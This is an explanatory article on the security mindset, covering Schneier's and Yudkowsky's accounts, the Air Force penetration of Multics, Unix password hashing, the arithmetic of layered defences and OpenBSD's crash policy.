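# The security mindset: how security engineers think about failure, and whether it applies to AI alignment

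## What does the security mindset ask people to do?

The security mindset is the habit of asking how a system can fail, and how somebody could make it fail, while most people ask only whether it works. The term comes from computer security, which protects computers and their data from theft and tampering, but people also apply the habit to door locks, elections and parcel delivery. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, have since adopted the term and disagree about whether the mindset applies to their problem.

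Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, explained the security mindset to general readers in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (*Wired*, 2008). He began with a toy ant farm. The box he opened held no ants, only a card for the buyer's address. The company would then mail a tube of live ants to that address. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to anybody whose address he wrote on the card.

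Schneier's next example was SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables so they can later prove ownership. He thought it a better idea to paint his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and then call the police. Another example came from a student in a computer-security course at the University of Washington, who had collected her car after a service by giving the attendant only her last name. Most customers would be glad of the convenience, but Schneier wanted to know whether anyone who knew a customer's last name could drive away that customer's car.

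Each of these businesses designed its procedure for honest customers. The ant company assumes that buyers write their own addresses, the makers of SmartWater assume that people paint their own goods, and the dealership assumes that whoever gives the name owns the car. Nobody checks these assumptions, so a person who notices this can use the procedure in a way its designers never considered. Schneier wrote that good engineering involves thinking about how to make things work, while the security mindset "involves thinking about how things can be made to fail". He added that people need not exploit the weaknesses they find, and that this way of seeing is unnatural for most people and harder to teach than any technical subject.

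Security professionals have never agreed on a definition of the security mindset. For *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having it. They sorted the descriptions into three activities: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them for hidden flaws, and evaluating how much those flaws matter in context. The car dealership example fits this scheme well. The student noticed that the attendant had asked only for a name, worked out how a thief could use that, and considered whether the dealership had good reason to be lax (Schneier wondered about its liability and insurance). Because the researchers chose people who already claimed the mindset, their findings describe how practitioners see themselves, not whether they build safer systems.

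### Some basic terms

An adversary is anyone who deliberately searches for inputs or actions that make a system fail, such as a thief or a tester the owner pays to break in. A vulnerability is a flaw that an adversary can use to make a system break its own rules. At the dealership, the rule is that a car goes back to its owner, and the vulnerability is that the attendant accepts a surname as proof of ownership.

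A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back. A key is the secret value that controls the procedure. In the simplest kind of cipher, two people who share a key can read each other's messages, and so can anyone who steals the key.

A one-way hash is an easily computed function that turns a file of any length into a short string, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find a different file with the same one. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had reports of software flaws that they could not yet publish because the maintainers had not repaired the flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), they instead published hashes of some of the reports, using a standard function named SHA-3.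 Once the flaws are repaired and the reports are published, anyone can compute a report's hash and check whether it matches the one from April.

A system's input space is the set of all inputs it could receive. For a program, it is every string of bits that could arrive, and for the dealership, it is everything a person might say to the attendant.

### Why chosen inputs differ from accidents

Programmers already try to stop their programs from misbehaving, so a newcomer may wonder why security needs its own way of thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, answered with a calculation in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2017.

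Take a program that receives one kilobyte of input per session. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, each of them 0 or 1, so the input space has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ members, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that the program does what its designer intended on nearly all of these and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of them. That is a great many bad inputs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Even so, the chance that a random input is a bad one is

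10¹⁰⁰ ÷ 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰.

A computer that had fed the program a billion random inputs every second since the universe began, about 13.8 billion years (4 × 10¹⁷ seconds) ago, would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ inputs. The expected number of bad ones is 4 × 10²⁶ × 10⁻²³⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻²²⁷⁴. Giving every atom in the universe such a computer would raise this only to 4 × 10⁻²¹⁹⁴, so for practical purposes the program never fails on random inputs.

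An adversary who understands the program decides which misbehaviour he wants and reasons backwards through the code to an input that produces it. The size of the input space hardly matters to him, because he is not searching all of it. A program that could run on random inputs for billions of years without failing may therefore fail within hours when a capable person tries to break it.

The figure of 10⁻²³⁰⁰ holds only if, as Yudkowsky says, inputs arrive independently of whether they are bad. In real use, people leave fields blank, paste in too much text and press the button twice. Bad inputs are often close to these mistakes, which is why everyday testing catches so many bugs. The calculation applies to the remaining faults, which no amount of ordinary use would reveal.

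Carlini and colleagues describe a fault of this kind in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. In the common H.264 video format, each frame consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. An entry in the table can hold a number up to 65,535, and the programmers used that top value to mean "no slice owns this yet". The counter that numbers the slices has no such limit. Real video uses only a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never reaches 65,535. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, so that the last slice is number 65,535. When the decoder reaches that slice, it treats a part of the picture that does not exist as belonging to the slice, writes data outside the proper area of memory, and crashes.

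The choice of marker dates from 2003, and a 2010 revision of the code turned it into a vulnerability. Sixteen years of fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes, failed to find it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had run the faulty line five million times. The line does harm only when the slice counter is at one particular value. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw in a directed search, in which the model typically reads the code, proposes a possible weakness and runs the program to test it. Carlini and colleagues do not rate the flaw as critical and doubt that anyone could easily build a working attack. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its model well, but the evidence for the flaw does not rest on the company's word alone, since FFmpeg's maintainers have repaired it.

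Yudkowsky also concluded that security is hard because of optimization, meaning any systematic force that selects for particular outcomes and so pushes a system into rare states. This matters for his later argument about AI. When one character in the dialogue says that the difficulty lies in outwitting an enemy who may be cleverer than the programmer, the other calls this almost right. The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky in part. The probability rises from 10⁻²³⁰⁰ to near-certainty entirely because a directed search replaces a random draw, whatever the searcher's motive. The arithmetic doesn't show whether a given AI system contains such a search.

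### Engineers and failure

Some readers objected to Schneier's remark that this thinking is unnatural for engineers. Within three hours of his reposting the essay on his blog as *The Security Mindset*, a reader signing as Fred P replied that good engineering requires thinking about failures, "intentional or non-intentional", and how to cope with them. Another reader cited Henry Petroski, whose book *To Engineer Is Human* treats engineering as the art of foreseeing failure. A third gave the example of joining two expensive castings. A lazy engineer uses the strongest bolt that fits, while a good one realizes that something has to break under enough stress and picks a bolt that will snap before the casting does.

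This is a fair defence of engineers, and Schneier's sentence is too broad. A commenter named Pat Cahalan agreed that engineers must consider failure, but said the failures they examine are mostly "unintelligent" ones, such as a sideways force on a building beyond what the design allows, a flood that changes the soil under it, or lightning on a power line. Security professionals study failures that an intelligent person causes on purpose. A test engineer with 17 years at an electronics plant agreed. He described himself as professionally paranoid about equipment that breaks down by itself and users who press the wrong button, but said he did not design against sabotage. These are the impressions of security blog readers, none of whom offered data on engineers in general.

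Schneier had drawn the same distinction nine years earlier. *Why Computers Are Insecure* (1999) compared security with safety engineering, which keeps a system working despite random faults, and said that security must cope with an adversary who forces faults at the worst time and in the worst way. He called safety engineering "programming Murphy's computer", after the law that whatever can go wrong will, and security "programming Satan's computer". The second phrase comes from *Programming Satan's computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995), which applied it to protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify one another. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding bugs in well-known ones years after publication, because an opponent on the network can alter the messages at will.

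In 2003, Schneier used an airport X-ray machine to illustrate the difference between accidents and attacks, in an example that Avolio quoted on his blog. The machine can spot a knife that a traveller has left in her bag by accident, but an attacker chooses a knife made of a material that hardly shows up on X-rays and places it at an angle that hides it.

The difference also changes what a test can prove. In 1999, Schneier gave the example of an encrypted telephone. Its makers can place and receive calls, try to eavesdrop and fail, and still have no idea whether it is secure, because a more skilled eavesdropper might succeed.

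Pavlovic and Seidel (2025) write in the textbook *Security Science (SecSci)* that every branch of engineering promises a system will behave in a certain way if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. For example, a bridge will stand if the load stays below a certain weight. Such promises are useful as long as the environment is passive, because the assumptions then stay true for a while. In security, the environment includes people who are working to make the assumptions false.

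Not every engineer accepted the distinction. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed Schneier's essay in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). A commenter named Richard replied that in systems where many processes run at once, chance is "more devious than any human adversary" after a few billion events. When he had to guarantee that such a system was sound, he treated its possible failures as if they were deliberate attacks, because that was the best way to do the job. He is right about faults caused by rare coincidences of timing. If a coincidence has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring at each event and the system handles a billion events a second, it happens about once a second, and an engineer who assumes the worst does the same work as a security specialist.

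The two differ when an accidental failure is much less likely, as another comment on the same page shows. Some document formats mark the beginning and end of an attachment with a random sequence of bytes. A 32-byte sequence has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 10⁷⁷, so a programmer can sensibly skip checking whether it also occurs inside the attachment. But if the program builds the sequence from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter, someone who knows these can predict the sequence and plant it inside an attachment. The commenter put the chance of a match at at least one in a hundred. The programmer's reasoning still holds against accidents and fails only against someone who can choose what goes into the file.

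Cahalan, however, cautioned that in practice it is often wiser to listen to the engineer than to the security specialist, because natural accidents can be orders of magnitude more likely than malicious misuse.

### Two pieces of advice under one name

People who recommend the security mindset often don't distinguish between two claims. The first is that a designer should look for attacks by asking what a thief or forger would try. Schneier's essay is mostly about this, and he says that anyone can practise it by looking at the world from an attacker's perspective. The second is that a designer should distrust her own assumptions, including the ones that make her think the system is safe. Felten leans towards this second claim when he advises against relying too much on one's own cleverness, since somebody cleverer and more motivated is surely out there. Yudkowsky describes it as "defending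 against mistakes in your own assumptions" and considers it the harder of two levels of skill.

Looking for attacks is different from distrusting your assumptions. A programmer who looks for attacks on a program that expects one-kilobyte inputs will send it thousands of strange inputs of that length and fix whatever breaks. If she distrusts her assumptions, she will ask why she expects the input to be one kilobyte long and what the program does when it gets a megabyte.

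## Where did the idea come from?

People practised the security mindset for decades before it had a name, some for fun and others for the US Air Force.

### Phone phreaks and hackers

In the 1960s, American telephone exchanges controlled long-distance calls with tones sent down the same line as the callers' voices. A tone of 2,600 hertz signalled to the far exchange that the line was idle. Phone phreaks, hobbyists who explored the network, found that they could make this tone themselves and then route calls without paying. John Draper used a toy whistle from a cereal box, and others built tone generators called blue boxes, which Ron Rosenbaum described in *Esquire* in 1971. The engineers had assumed that only telephone equipment would send control tones.

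Steven Levy's history *Hackers* (1984) begins with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), many of them from its model railway club, who gained access to the institute's computers in the late 1950s and wanted to know everything the machines could do. The Jargon File, a glossary that hackers compiled, defines a hacker as someone who enjoys exploring programmable systems and stretching their capabilities. It calls people who break into systems "crackers". Hackers in the older sense had the curiosity that Schneier later described, but they did not necessarily care about defending anything.

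MIT's programmers responded to this curiosity in two ways. According to Levy, the hackers who wrote their own operating system (the program that runs a computer and controls access to its files) gave every user a command that crashed the machine, which took the fun out of crashing it. Van Vleck, who helped develop another operating system, Multics, recalls in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that some MIT programmers kept up a tradition of "breaking into everything", and that he and his fellow developers took this as a reason to build a system those programmers couldn't break.

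### Time-sharing and tiger teams

Early computers ran one person's program at a time. Time-sharing systems, which spread in the 1960s, kept many users' programs in memory at once and let each user work from a separate terminal. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the US military's concern with computer security to this change. Universities mostly wanted to stop one program from accidentally overwriting another. The military also had to stop users from reading secrets, and it had to plan for users who might try.

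In April 1967, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government, opened a conference session on computer security. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), he asked whether a foreign government might send its professional spies after a computer network. At the same session, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency said that designers must consider users' programs "to be hostile". RAND staff had by then broken into some early time-sharing systems on the government's behalf.

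Ware later led a task force for the Pentagon, which produced the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970). Its writers admitted that a well-stocked technical library would contain everything in the report, but they classified it because officials' involvement might make it look like government policy. It stayed classified until October 1975, according to RAND's later edition. The task force proposed that computers label users and files as secret, top secret and so on, and block users from opening files above their clearance. It also recognized that nobody could test an operating system under every possible set of conditions.

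Roger Schell, an Air Force major, complained that Ware's group had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions. In 1972 he commissioned a second study from a panel under the consultant James P. Anderson (not the Anderson who co-wrote *Programming Satan's computer*). In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel blamed designers who "never considered other than a benign environment" and so treated every violation as an accident. The panel wanted them to plan for a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the machine.

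Part of the panel's evidence came from tiger teams, groups of specialists who try to break into a system with its owner's permission. No known tiger team had yet failed to break in. The Jargon File traces the term to military teams that tested physical security and left notes in safes saying that someone had stolen the codebooks.

### The attack on Multics

Schell had worked on Multics as a doctoral student at MIT, and the Air Force now hoped to run it at the Pentagon for users with different clearances. Honeywell, which sold Multics, at first turned down a proposal to strengthen its security because it considered the system secure enough already. Schell and Paul Karger, a second lieutenant who had worked on Multics as an undergraduate, set out to show that it was not. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) covers their work from March 1972 to June 1973, and they reprinted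 it with a commentary in 2002.

They began by looking for accidental hardware failures. Over a year, they ran a program in the background for 1,100 hours that tried once a minute to break one of the hardware's protection rules, in case a worn component let it through. No component failed, but the tests uncovered an unusual arrangement of instructions that made the processor skip its permission check every time. Honeywell told them informally that its engineers had introduced the fault while modifying the machine at MIT, and had then made the same modification everywhere else.

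A second flaw was in software. When a user's program asked the supervisor (the privileged core of the operating system) to store a result, it supplied the address where the supervisor should store it. A checking routine first followed the address to confirm that the user could write there. But the machine supported a kind of address that pointed to a new location each time it was followed. The checker followed it to a permitted location, and the supervisor then followed it to a forbidden one and wrote there. The programmers had not considered that an address could change between the check and the use.

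With flaws like these, Karger and Schell could alter protected memory, including Multics's record of who each user was. Multics kept two copies of each user's name, one for printing and one for deciding which files the user could open. They changed only the second, so the list of people logged in still showed the attacker's real name while he read other people's files. They could also reset the date on which a file was last modified, using a routine meant for restoring backups. When an early attempt crashed a system, the maintenance staff blamed a disk error.

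They also planted trap doors, hidden pieces of code that give access to anyone who knows a secret key. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) describes how they put a harmless one into the version of Multics that MIT was preparing for Honeywell's next computer, the 6180, and confirmed that Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon. Auditors at General Motors found it about a year after the 1974 report came out. Van Vleck, however, writes that nobody ever discovered a trap door in a 6180 Multics. Karger and Schell's account is more detailed and more likely to be right, though Van Vleck may have meant a working trap door, and theirs could do no harm until one instruction was changed. Karger and Schell also pointed out that a compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, could insert such a trap door by itself.

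Karger and Schell estimated that the break-ins took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time, not counting the hardware tests and the work of unscrambling passwords. They judged that the work required the skill of a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of Multics. Knowing the system helped them, but they used no privileged accounts for the break-ins, and any user at MIT could read the source code.

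### How they reported it

The team kept its notes and the recovered passwords in a safe approved for top-secret papers, and published only after the flaws it described were repaired. In early 1973 the team briefed Honeywell, which removed one of the trap doors before it could reach other customers. Van Vleck learned of the break-in at a meeting at Honeywell, where the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper.

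Honeywell then told a Phoenix newspaper that the Air Force had found some problems, that all of them were fixed, and that the Air Force now certified Multics as secure. The first claim was true, but according to Karger and Schell the other two were false. On 14 September 1973 they broke into a 6180 at Honeywell's Phoenix plant and made a passage from the press release appear on the operator's console. It took Honeywell until March 1974 to work out how they had done it.

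MIT kept its own record of unrepaired flaws. In *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, Saltzer (1974) sent the current version to 19 named people, including Schell and Van Vleck. Most owners of broken systems refused to release any details. Karger and Schell thought this secrecy did nothing to stop a skilled attacker and slowed down the people looking for a proper solution.

### Why they rejected "penetrate and patch"

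Security specialists used the term "penetrate and patch" for fixing the hole after a successful break-in and trying again. Anderson's panel called patching "futile" for systems that hold secrets at several levels. It described a large system whose owner and manufacturer had made over 250 changes after a break-in. Repairs and testing took 10 to 15 person-years. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of work, so the defenders had used at least 500 times as much labour as the attackers.

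The panel estimated what each kind of repair would cost the owner, and what it would then cost a malicious user to break in:

| What the owner does | Cost to the owner | Cost to break in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rebuilds selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigns the whole system | $10 million | Blocked |

These are rough guesses by people who were asking for about $8 million to develop a secure system, and nobody had yet built the kind of system in the last row. The 250-change repair is better evidence, although it is a single case and the panel did not name the system.

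The argument against patching holds whatever the prices. A tiger team that breaks in proves that a flaw exists, but if it fails, Anderson wrote, the security of the system is unknown, as with Schneier's encrypted telephone. Testing has little chance of finding a trap door that opens only for a secret key. If the designers followed no consistent principle, nobody can say where the checks should be, so nobody can tell when the repairs are complete.

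One of the Multics flaws shows how this happens. The supervisor's programmers had relied on a register, a small storage slot in the processor, that ordinary programs could not change. Later, for other reasons, the designers let ordinary programs change it, so somebody had to search the supervisor for code that still depended on the old rule. The search was never finished. Karger and Schell guessed this and found a piece of code it had missed. Like the panel, they recommended rebuilding the system around a small core that checks every access and can be verified in full.

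Some researchers still defended tiger teams. In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues argued that penetration testing was a cost-effective way to improve an operating system until secure cores were available, and that it taught the testers a good deal. Karger and Schell, one of whom then worked in a laboratory that did such testing professionally, agreed in 2002 that it finds some flaws worth repairing, but they objected to treating a failed attack as proof of safety. Looking back on the early years, Landwehr (1994) judged that finding and removing flaws had mostly been an endless task.

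The alternative to patching never got a full trial on Multics. In August 1976 the Air Force ordered an end to all its computer-security development, including the work on a new core. Schell (1979) wrote a passage as a foreign adversary who is pleased to report that the Americans have stopped working on the one technology that would keep him out. Multics still got its other security improvements, but most of the industry went on patching.

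### The fights over disclosure

While vendors repaired flaws one at a time, people argued about who should hear of a flaw before it was fixed. After a self-copying program disabled much of the early internet in 1988, the US government funded a coordination centre, CERT, which passed reports to vendors and withheld the details until there was a fix. Critics complained that vendors left these reports unresolved for months or years. From 1993 they could use the Bugtraq mailing list, where members published flaws in full, sometimes with working attack code.

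Supporters of full disclosure said that attackers often knew about the flaws already and that vendors acted only under public pressure. Opponents replied that published attack code armed people who could never have written it. Both were right about some cases, since skilled spies gained little from Bugtraq, as Karger and Schell's 1974 argument would predict, while unskilled vandals gained a lot. In 2000 CERT moved towards a compromise, saying it would normally publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a fix.

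Schneier changed his mind about cryptography during the same decade. His *Applied Cryptography* (1994) was a manual of ciphers and protocols that presented mathematics as a defence even against governments. In *Secrets and Lies* (2000) he said he was writing partly to correct his mistake of treating cryptography as the answer. A colleague had told him that the world was full of bad security systems designed by people who had read *Applied Cryptography*. As a consultant, he found that the weak points were in the hardware, software, networks and people around the mathematics. For example, a strong cipher does not help if the program using it leaves the key in a readable file.

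Schneier concluded that some attacks would always get past prevention, so organizations also had to detect and respond to them. His company sold network monitoring, so he had a commercial interest in saying so. Karger and Schell were sceptical of monitoring. They had rehearsed their attacks on one Multics machine before using them on another, then erased the traces, and they expected any professional to do the same. They still believed that engineers could build a system with a secure core.

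### Who coined the phrase?

The phrase "security mindset" was in use at least a year before Schneier's 2008 essay. *Security Reviews* (2007), a page for Tadayoshi Kohno's computer-security course at the University of Washington that winter, called the security mindset one of the most important things to learn and explained it as "how to think about security".

The first use of the phrase "security mindset" is unknown. An editor of the term's entry on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI alignment, was also unsure of its origin. Both words are common, and someone may well have put them together long before 2007. Schneier may have taken the phrase from Kohno, whose teaching he praised in his essay, or both men may have picked it up from colleagues.

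## How does ordinary paranoia differ from the deeper security mindset?

In the dialogue that MIRI published, Yudkowsky distinguished two skills. Ordinary paranoia is looking for attacks and blocking each one. The harder skill, which one character proposes calling "deep security", is distrusting your own assumptions. This includes redesigning a system so that its safety depends on fewer of them. Yudkowsky worried that people who had learned ordinary paranoia would think they had both skills.

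His main example is a file of passwords. Coral, a security professional, explains it to Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet.

### The password file

The simplest way for a computer to check passwords is to keep a file of them and compare what the user types with the entry. This is safe only if no unauthorized person reads the file. Morris and Thompson (1979), in *Password Security*, wrote that the Unix operating system began this way, and that on earlier systems the assumption of secrecy had failed "with frightening frequency". In the early 1960s, Morris was using an MIT time-sharing system when one administrator edited the password file while another edited the daily message that users saw on logging in. A software error, not an attack, swapped the two temporary files, and for a time the computer printed everyone's passwords on every terminal that logged in.

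An ordinary paranoid programmer hides the file in a special area of the disk, guarded by special code. Her safety story, meaning her reasons for believing the system is secure, now assumes that this code has no bugs and that nobody can reach the disk without going through it. Both assumptions are doubtful, because rarely used code tends to keep its bugs, and operators copy disks to backup tapes that anyone holding them can read.

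Amber suggests encrypting the file. A thief would then have to steal both the file and the key. But the computer must decrypt the file to check a password, so the key is somewhere in the machine. The programmer has to assume that nobody will find the key or trick the computer into decrypting the file.

Coral then asks why Amber doesn't encrypt the key as well, and keep going until there are seven keys in seven places. Amber finds this silly but can't say why. Coral explains that the design assumes stealing the seventh key is a separate feat from stealing the first two. Someone who has read the encrypted file and one key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and could read the other keys the same way.

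Her own solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password. At login, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the results. The computer can no longer recover anyone's password from the file, so the argument that the system is safe doesn't have to assume that nobody reads the file. It still has to assume that nobody can reverse the hash or guess the passwords.

A salt helps protect against guessing. It is a random value that the computer combines with each password before hashing and stores beside the result. Two users with the same password then have different entries, so a thief can't test one guess against everybody at once. Coral would still stop people from reading the file, but only as a second line of defence in case somebody has secretly broken the hash.

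Amber concludes that the better defence makes the system simpler. Coral replies that it makes the reasoning about the system simpler, because nobody has to argue about who can read the disk. Coral does not simply count assumptions, though, and would rather rely on two true ones than one false one.

### How Unix got its password system

Morris and Thompson of Bell Laboratories reached a similar design through a continuing contest between people who invented attacks on Unix and people who invented defences. They took the idea of storing only encrypted passwords from a 1968 book on time-sharing by Maurice Wilkes, and called it the "obvious solution". They used an encryption program that imitated a US Army cipher machine from the Second World War. Anyone who has the key can easily reverse that cipher, so they used the password itself as the key and encrypted a fixed text with it.

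For more than five years, people tried to reverse the calculation but found no method that was much use for break-ins. Guessing worked much better. Their computer could test a guess in 1.25 milliseconds, so it could try all 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) five-letter lower-case strings in about four hours and a dictionary of 250,000 words in about five minutes. Passwords were not yet salted, so checking a guess against the whole file took hardly longer than checking it against one entry.

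They then examined 3,289 passwords that users had chosen freely. Of these, 551 had three characters or fewer, 1,788 had four to six characters from a limited alphabet, and another 492 appeared in dictionaries, lists of names and similar sources. An attacker could therefore find 2,831 of the passwords, or 86 percent, with little effort.

One installation tried to solve this by issuing random passwords of eight letters and digits, which would have taken 112 years to search. But Morris and Thompson report that the program generating the passwords had only 32,768 (2¹⁵) possible starting values. A friendly user tried them all and had every password after about a minute of computer time. The administrators had guarded against short passwords but overlooked their assumption that the passwords were random.

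Morris and Thompson made guessing slower by running a new government cipher, DES, 25 times for each password, and they had their program prompt users to pick longer ones. They also added a salt with 4,096 possible values. Even at the old guessing speed, the salt would lengthen a dictionary search against a large file from five minutes to about two weeks, but it would not slow an attack on one particular user's password. The slow cipher also revealed which user names were real, because the computer ran it only if the name existed and so refused a wrong name half a second sooner. They fixed this by running the cipher every time.

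Taking the passwords out of the file fits Yudkowsky's description of deep security. Most of the other measures were ordinary paranoia, each added to stop an attack that somebody had tried or thought of. The hash alone would have protected few of those users, because it relied on passwords being hard to guess, and it took an attack to show that most of them were easy to guess.

Hashing also leaves assumptions that a designer could remove, as a former security consultant posting as daozaich pointed out in a comment on MIRI's dialogue on LessWrong. The server still receives the real password at every login, so an attacker who reads its memory or imitates its login page gets the password. Cryptographers have designed protocols that let users prove they know a password without sending it, but the commenter complained in 2017 that nobody used them.

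### The arithmetic of layered defences

Simple probability can show why the seven keys are a bad design. If three layers of defence each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). Seven such layers would fail together once in ten million.

Multiplying like this is valid only if one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely. In general, the chance that two layers both fail is the chance that one fails times the chance that the other fails *given that the first has failed*. For keys on the same disk, the second probability is close to 1.

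Suppose that half of each layer's one-in-ten chance of failure comes from a single flaw that lets the attacker read the whole disk. Then 5% of the time that flaw defeats every layer at once, however many there are. Coral adds that more code means more places for such a flaw. To allow for this, suppose instead that each layer fails independently one time in ten, and that the code for each has a further one-in-a-hundred chance of a bug that exposes everything. The illustrative percentages below give the chance that an attacker gets through all the layers.

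| Layers | Independent failures | One shared flaw | Each layer may add a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 6.8% |

In the last column, two layers are better than one, but seven are worse than two. Amber had made much the same point about locks on a door but couldn't explain it.

Redundancy still helps when the layers fail for different reasons. A commenter on the dialogue, niconiconi, gave the example of secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces held by different people, so that a thief has to get pieces from most or all of them. It works because getting one person's piece doesn't help much with getting the next. The commenter also mentioned Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers. The project encourages volunteers to run different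 operating systems so that one flaw won't expose them all, but the gain is small because they all run the same Tor program.

Coral accepts extra layers of defense as long as they don't make the system harder to understand and one layer is strong enough to hold by itself. She imagines an amateur who applies twenty home-made ciphers in sequence, reasoning that they can't all be breakable, and predicts that an intern at the National Security Agency would break them all in an afternoon.

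### Harmless failures

Felten's post on the CITP blog began by asking what harm it does to send a stranger some ants, as in Schneier's ant farm example. It probably does none, and Felten called such cases "harmless failures", in which an adversary can cause something odd but not directly damaging. He thought security people were right to dislike them anyway, because a clever adversary can combine several into a serious attack.

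His example was a story that Brian Krebs of the *Washington Post* had just reported. Companies that didn't want replies to their emails often gave a made-up return address at donotreply.com. Chet Faliszek, a programmer in Seattle, had bought that domain for fun in 2000, so the replies went to him. The emails he received included a bank's network diagrams and vulnerability data, customers' messages to Capital One, and mail from the Department of Homeland Security, according to the security blog Shostack + Friends (2008). Faliszek mostly gave up warning the senders because companies kept threatening to sue him for having their documents, according to Consumerist's *The Man Who Owns DoNotReply.com Knows All The Secrets Of The World* (2008).

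Felten saw two ways to avoid this. A company could think hard about what mail might reach that address and realize that some of it was sensitive. Or it could decide that the address looked harmless and avoid it anyway. "The first way protects you if you're clever; the second way always protects you," he wrote. Yudkowsky took this as a good statement of the harder skill. Someone with ordinary paranoia wonders how likely it is that an attacker will register the domain, and moves on to more urgent problems. Someone with the deeper skill notices that she is assuming the replies go nowhere, and looks for a design in which it doesn't matter whether that's true. She might use an address she controls, or stop returned emails from including the original text.

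"Always" is too strong, since a company can avoid only the oddities it notices. Another LessWrong commenter, Alex Mennen, also doubted that the example showed a separate skill. He thought the attack was so straightforward that missing it was a failure of ordinary paranoia. Stuart Armstrong replied that most things look obvious in retrospect. As a reader of Felten's post suggested, some of the senders may simply have assumed that people told not to reply wouldn't.

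### Is a crash a security bug?

Yudkowsky's other example is OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security. He wrote that its developers treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. An ordinary paranoid sees a crash as less serious than stolen data, but Coral sees it as proof that some of the code doesn't behave as its developers believe, so nobody knows what else that code might do.

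OpenBSD's description of its own work partly supports this. Its auditors read the system file by file, looking for ordinary mistakes, and fix them without first establishing whether an attacker could use them. Months later, some of the mistakes turned out to have been exploitable. Other repairs had removed one step of a complicated attack, the kind of combination Felten had in mind. One of the project's slides, *Code Audited for Errors*, calls it "not worth deciding" whether a bug is exploitable.

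But OpenBSD doesn't label every crash a security hole. It publishes some patches as "security fixes" and others as "reliability fixes", and has put crashes that outsiders can cause in the second group. In February 2007, Core Security reported that specially made network packets could crash OpenBSD. The developers repaired their development version within a week, but said it would be surprising if anyone could use the flaw to run code. According to Core Security's *OpenBSD's IPv6 mbufs Remote Kernel Buffer Overflow* (2007), the company produced an attack on 5 March that ran code with full control of the machine. OpenBSD issued patches for its released versions on 7 March as a reliability fix, and relabelled them a security fix two days later.

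The case supports Coral's reasoning even though it contradicts her description of OpenBSD. The crash showed that the developers had misunderstood part of their own code, and their estimate of the danger rested on the same misunderstanding. OpenBSD still uses the label "reliability fix", however. It applied the label in March 2026 when it patched a 27-year-old flaw that let outsiders crash the system with unusual packets. Plura's *OpenBSD 7.9* describes the flaw, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found.

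Some crashes are also deliberate. In a comment that a friend posted under the dialogue, an OpenBSD user explained that the system stops programs that break certain rules, because a stopped program can do no more harm. If the whole system crashes, it restarts with its core code rearranged at random, so an attacker who guessed wrong has to start again. So a crash should alarm a designer when she can't explain it.

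### Writing down the safety story

People can learn from a crash that a belief was wrong only if they held the belief clearly enough to notice. Coral therefore suggests writing down the safety story, checking that it includes every factual assumption, and asking of each one, "Do I really believe that?"

Amber starts with "the login system works to keep out attackers". Coral rejects this because it only states what Amber wants to happen. "Nobody can guess the password" has the same fault. Amber tries "the password is too hard to guess" and then "the password has high-enough entropy", but "too hard" and "enough" still depend on what she wants. (Entropy measures unpredictability: a password with 50 bits of it is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities.) Coral had hoped for two statements with no such words in them:

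- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy.
- No attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

If a password is equally likely to be any of 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) possibilities, a trillion (10¹²) guesses have roughly a one in 1,100 chance of finding it. Coral derives the limit of a trillion guesses from three assumptions: the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so he can make at most about 2.6 million × 300,000, or 780 billion, guesses.

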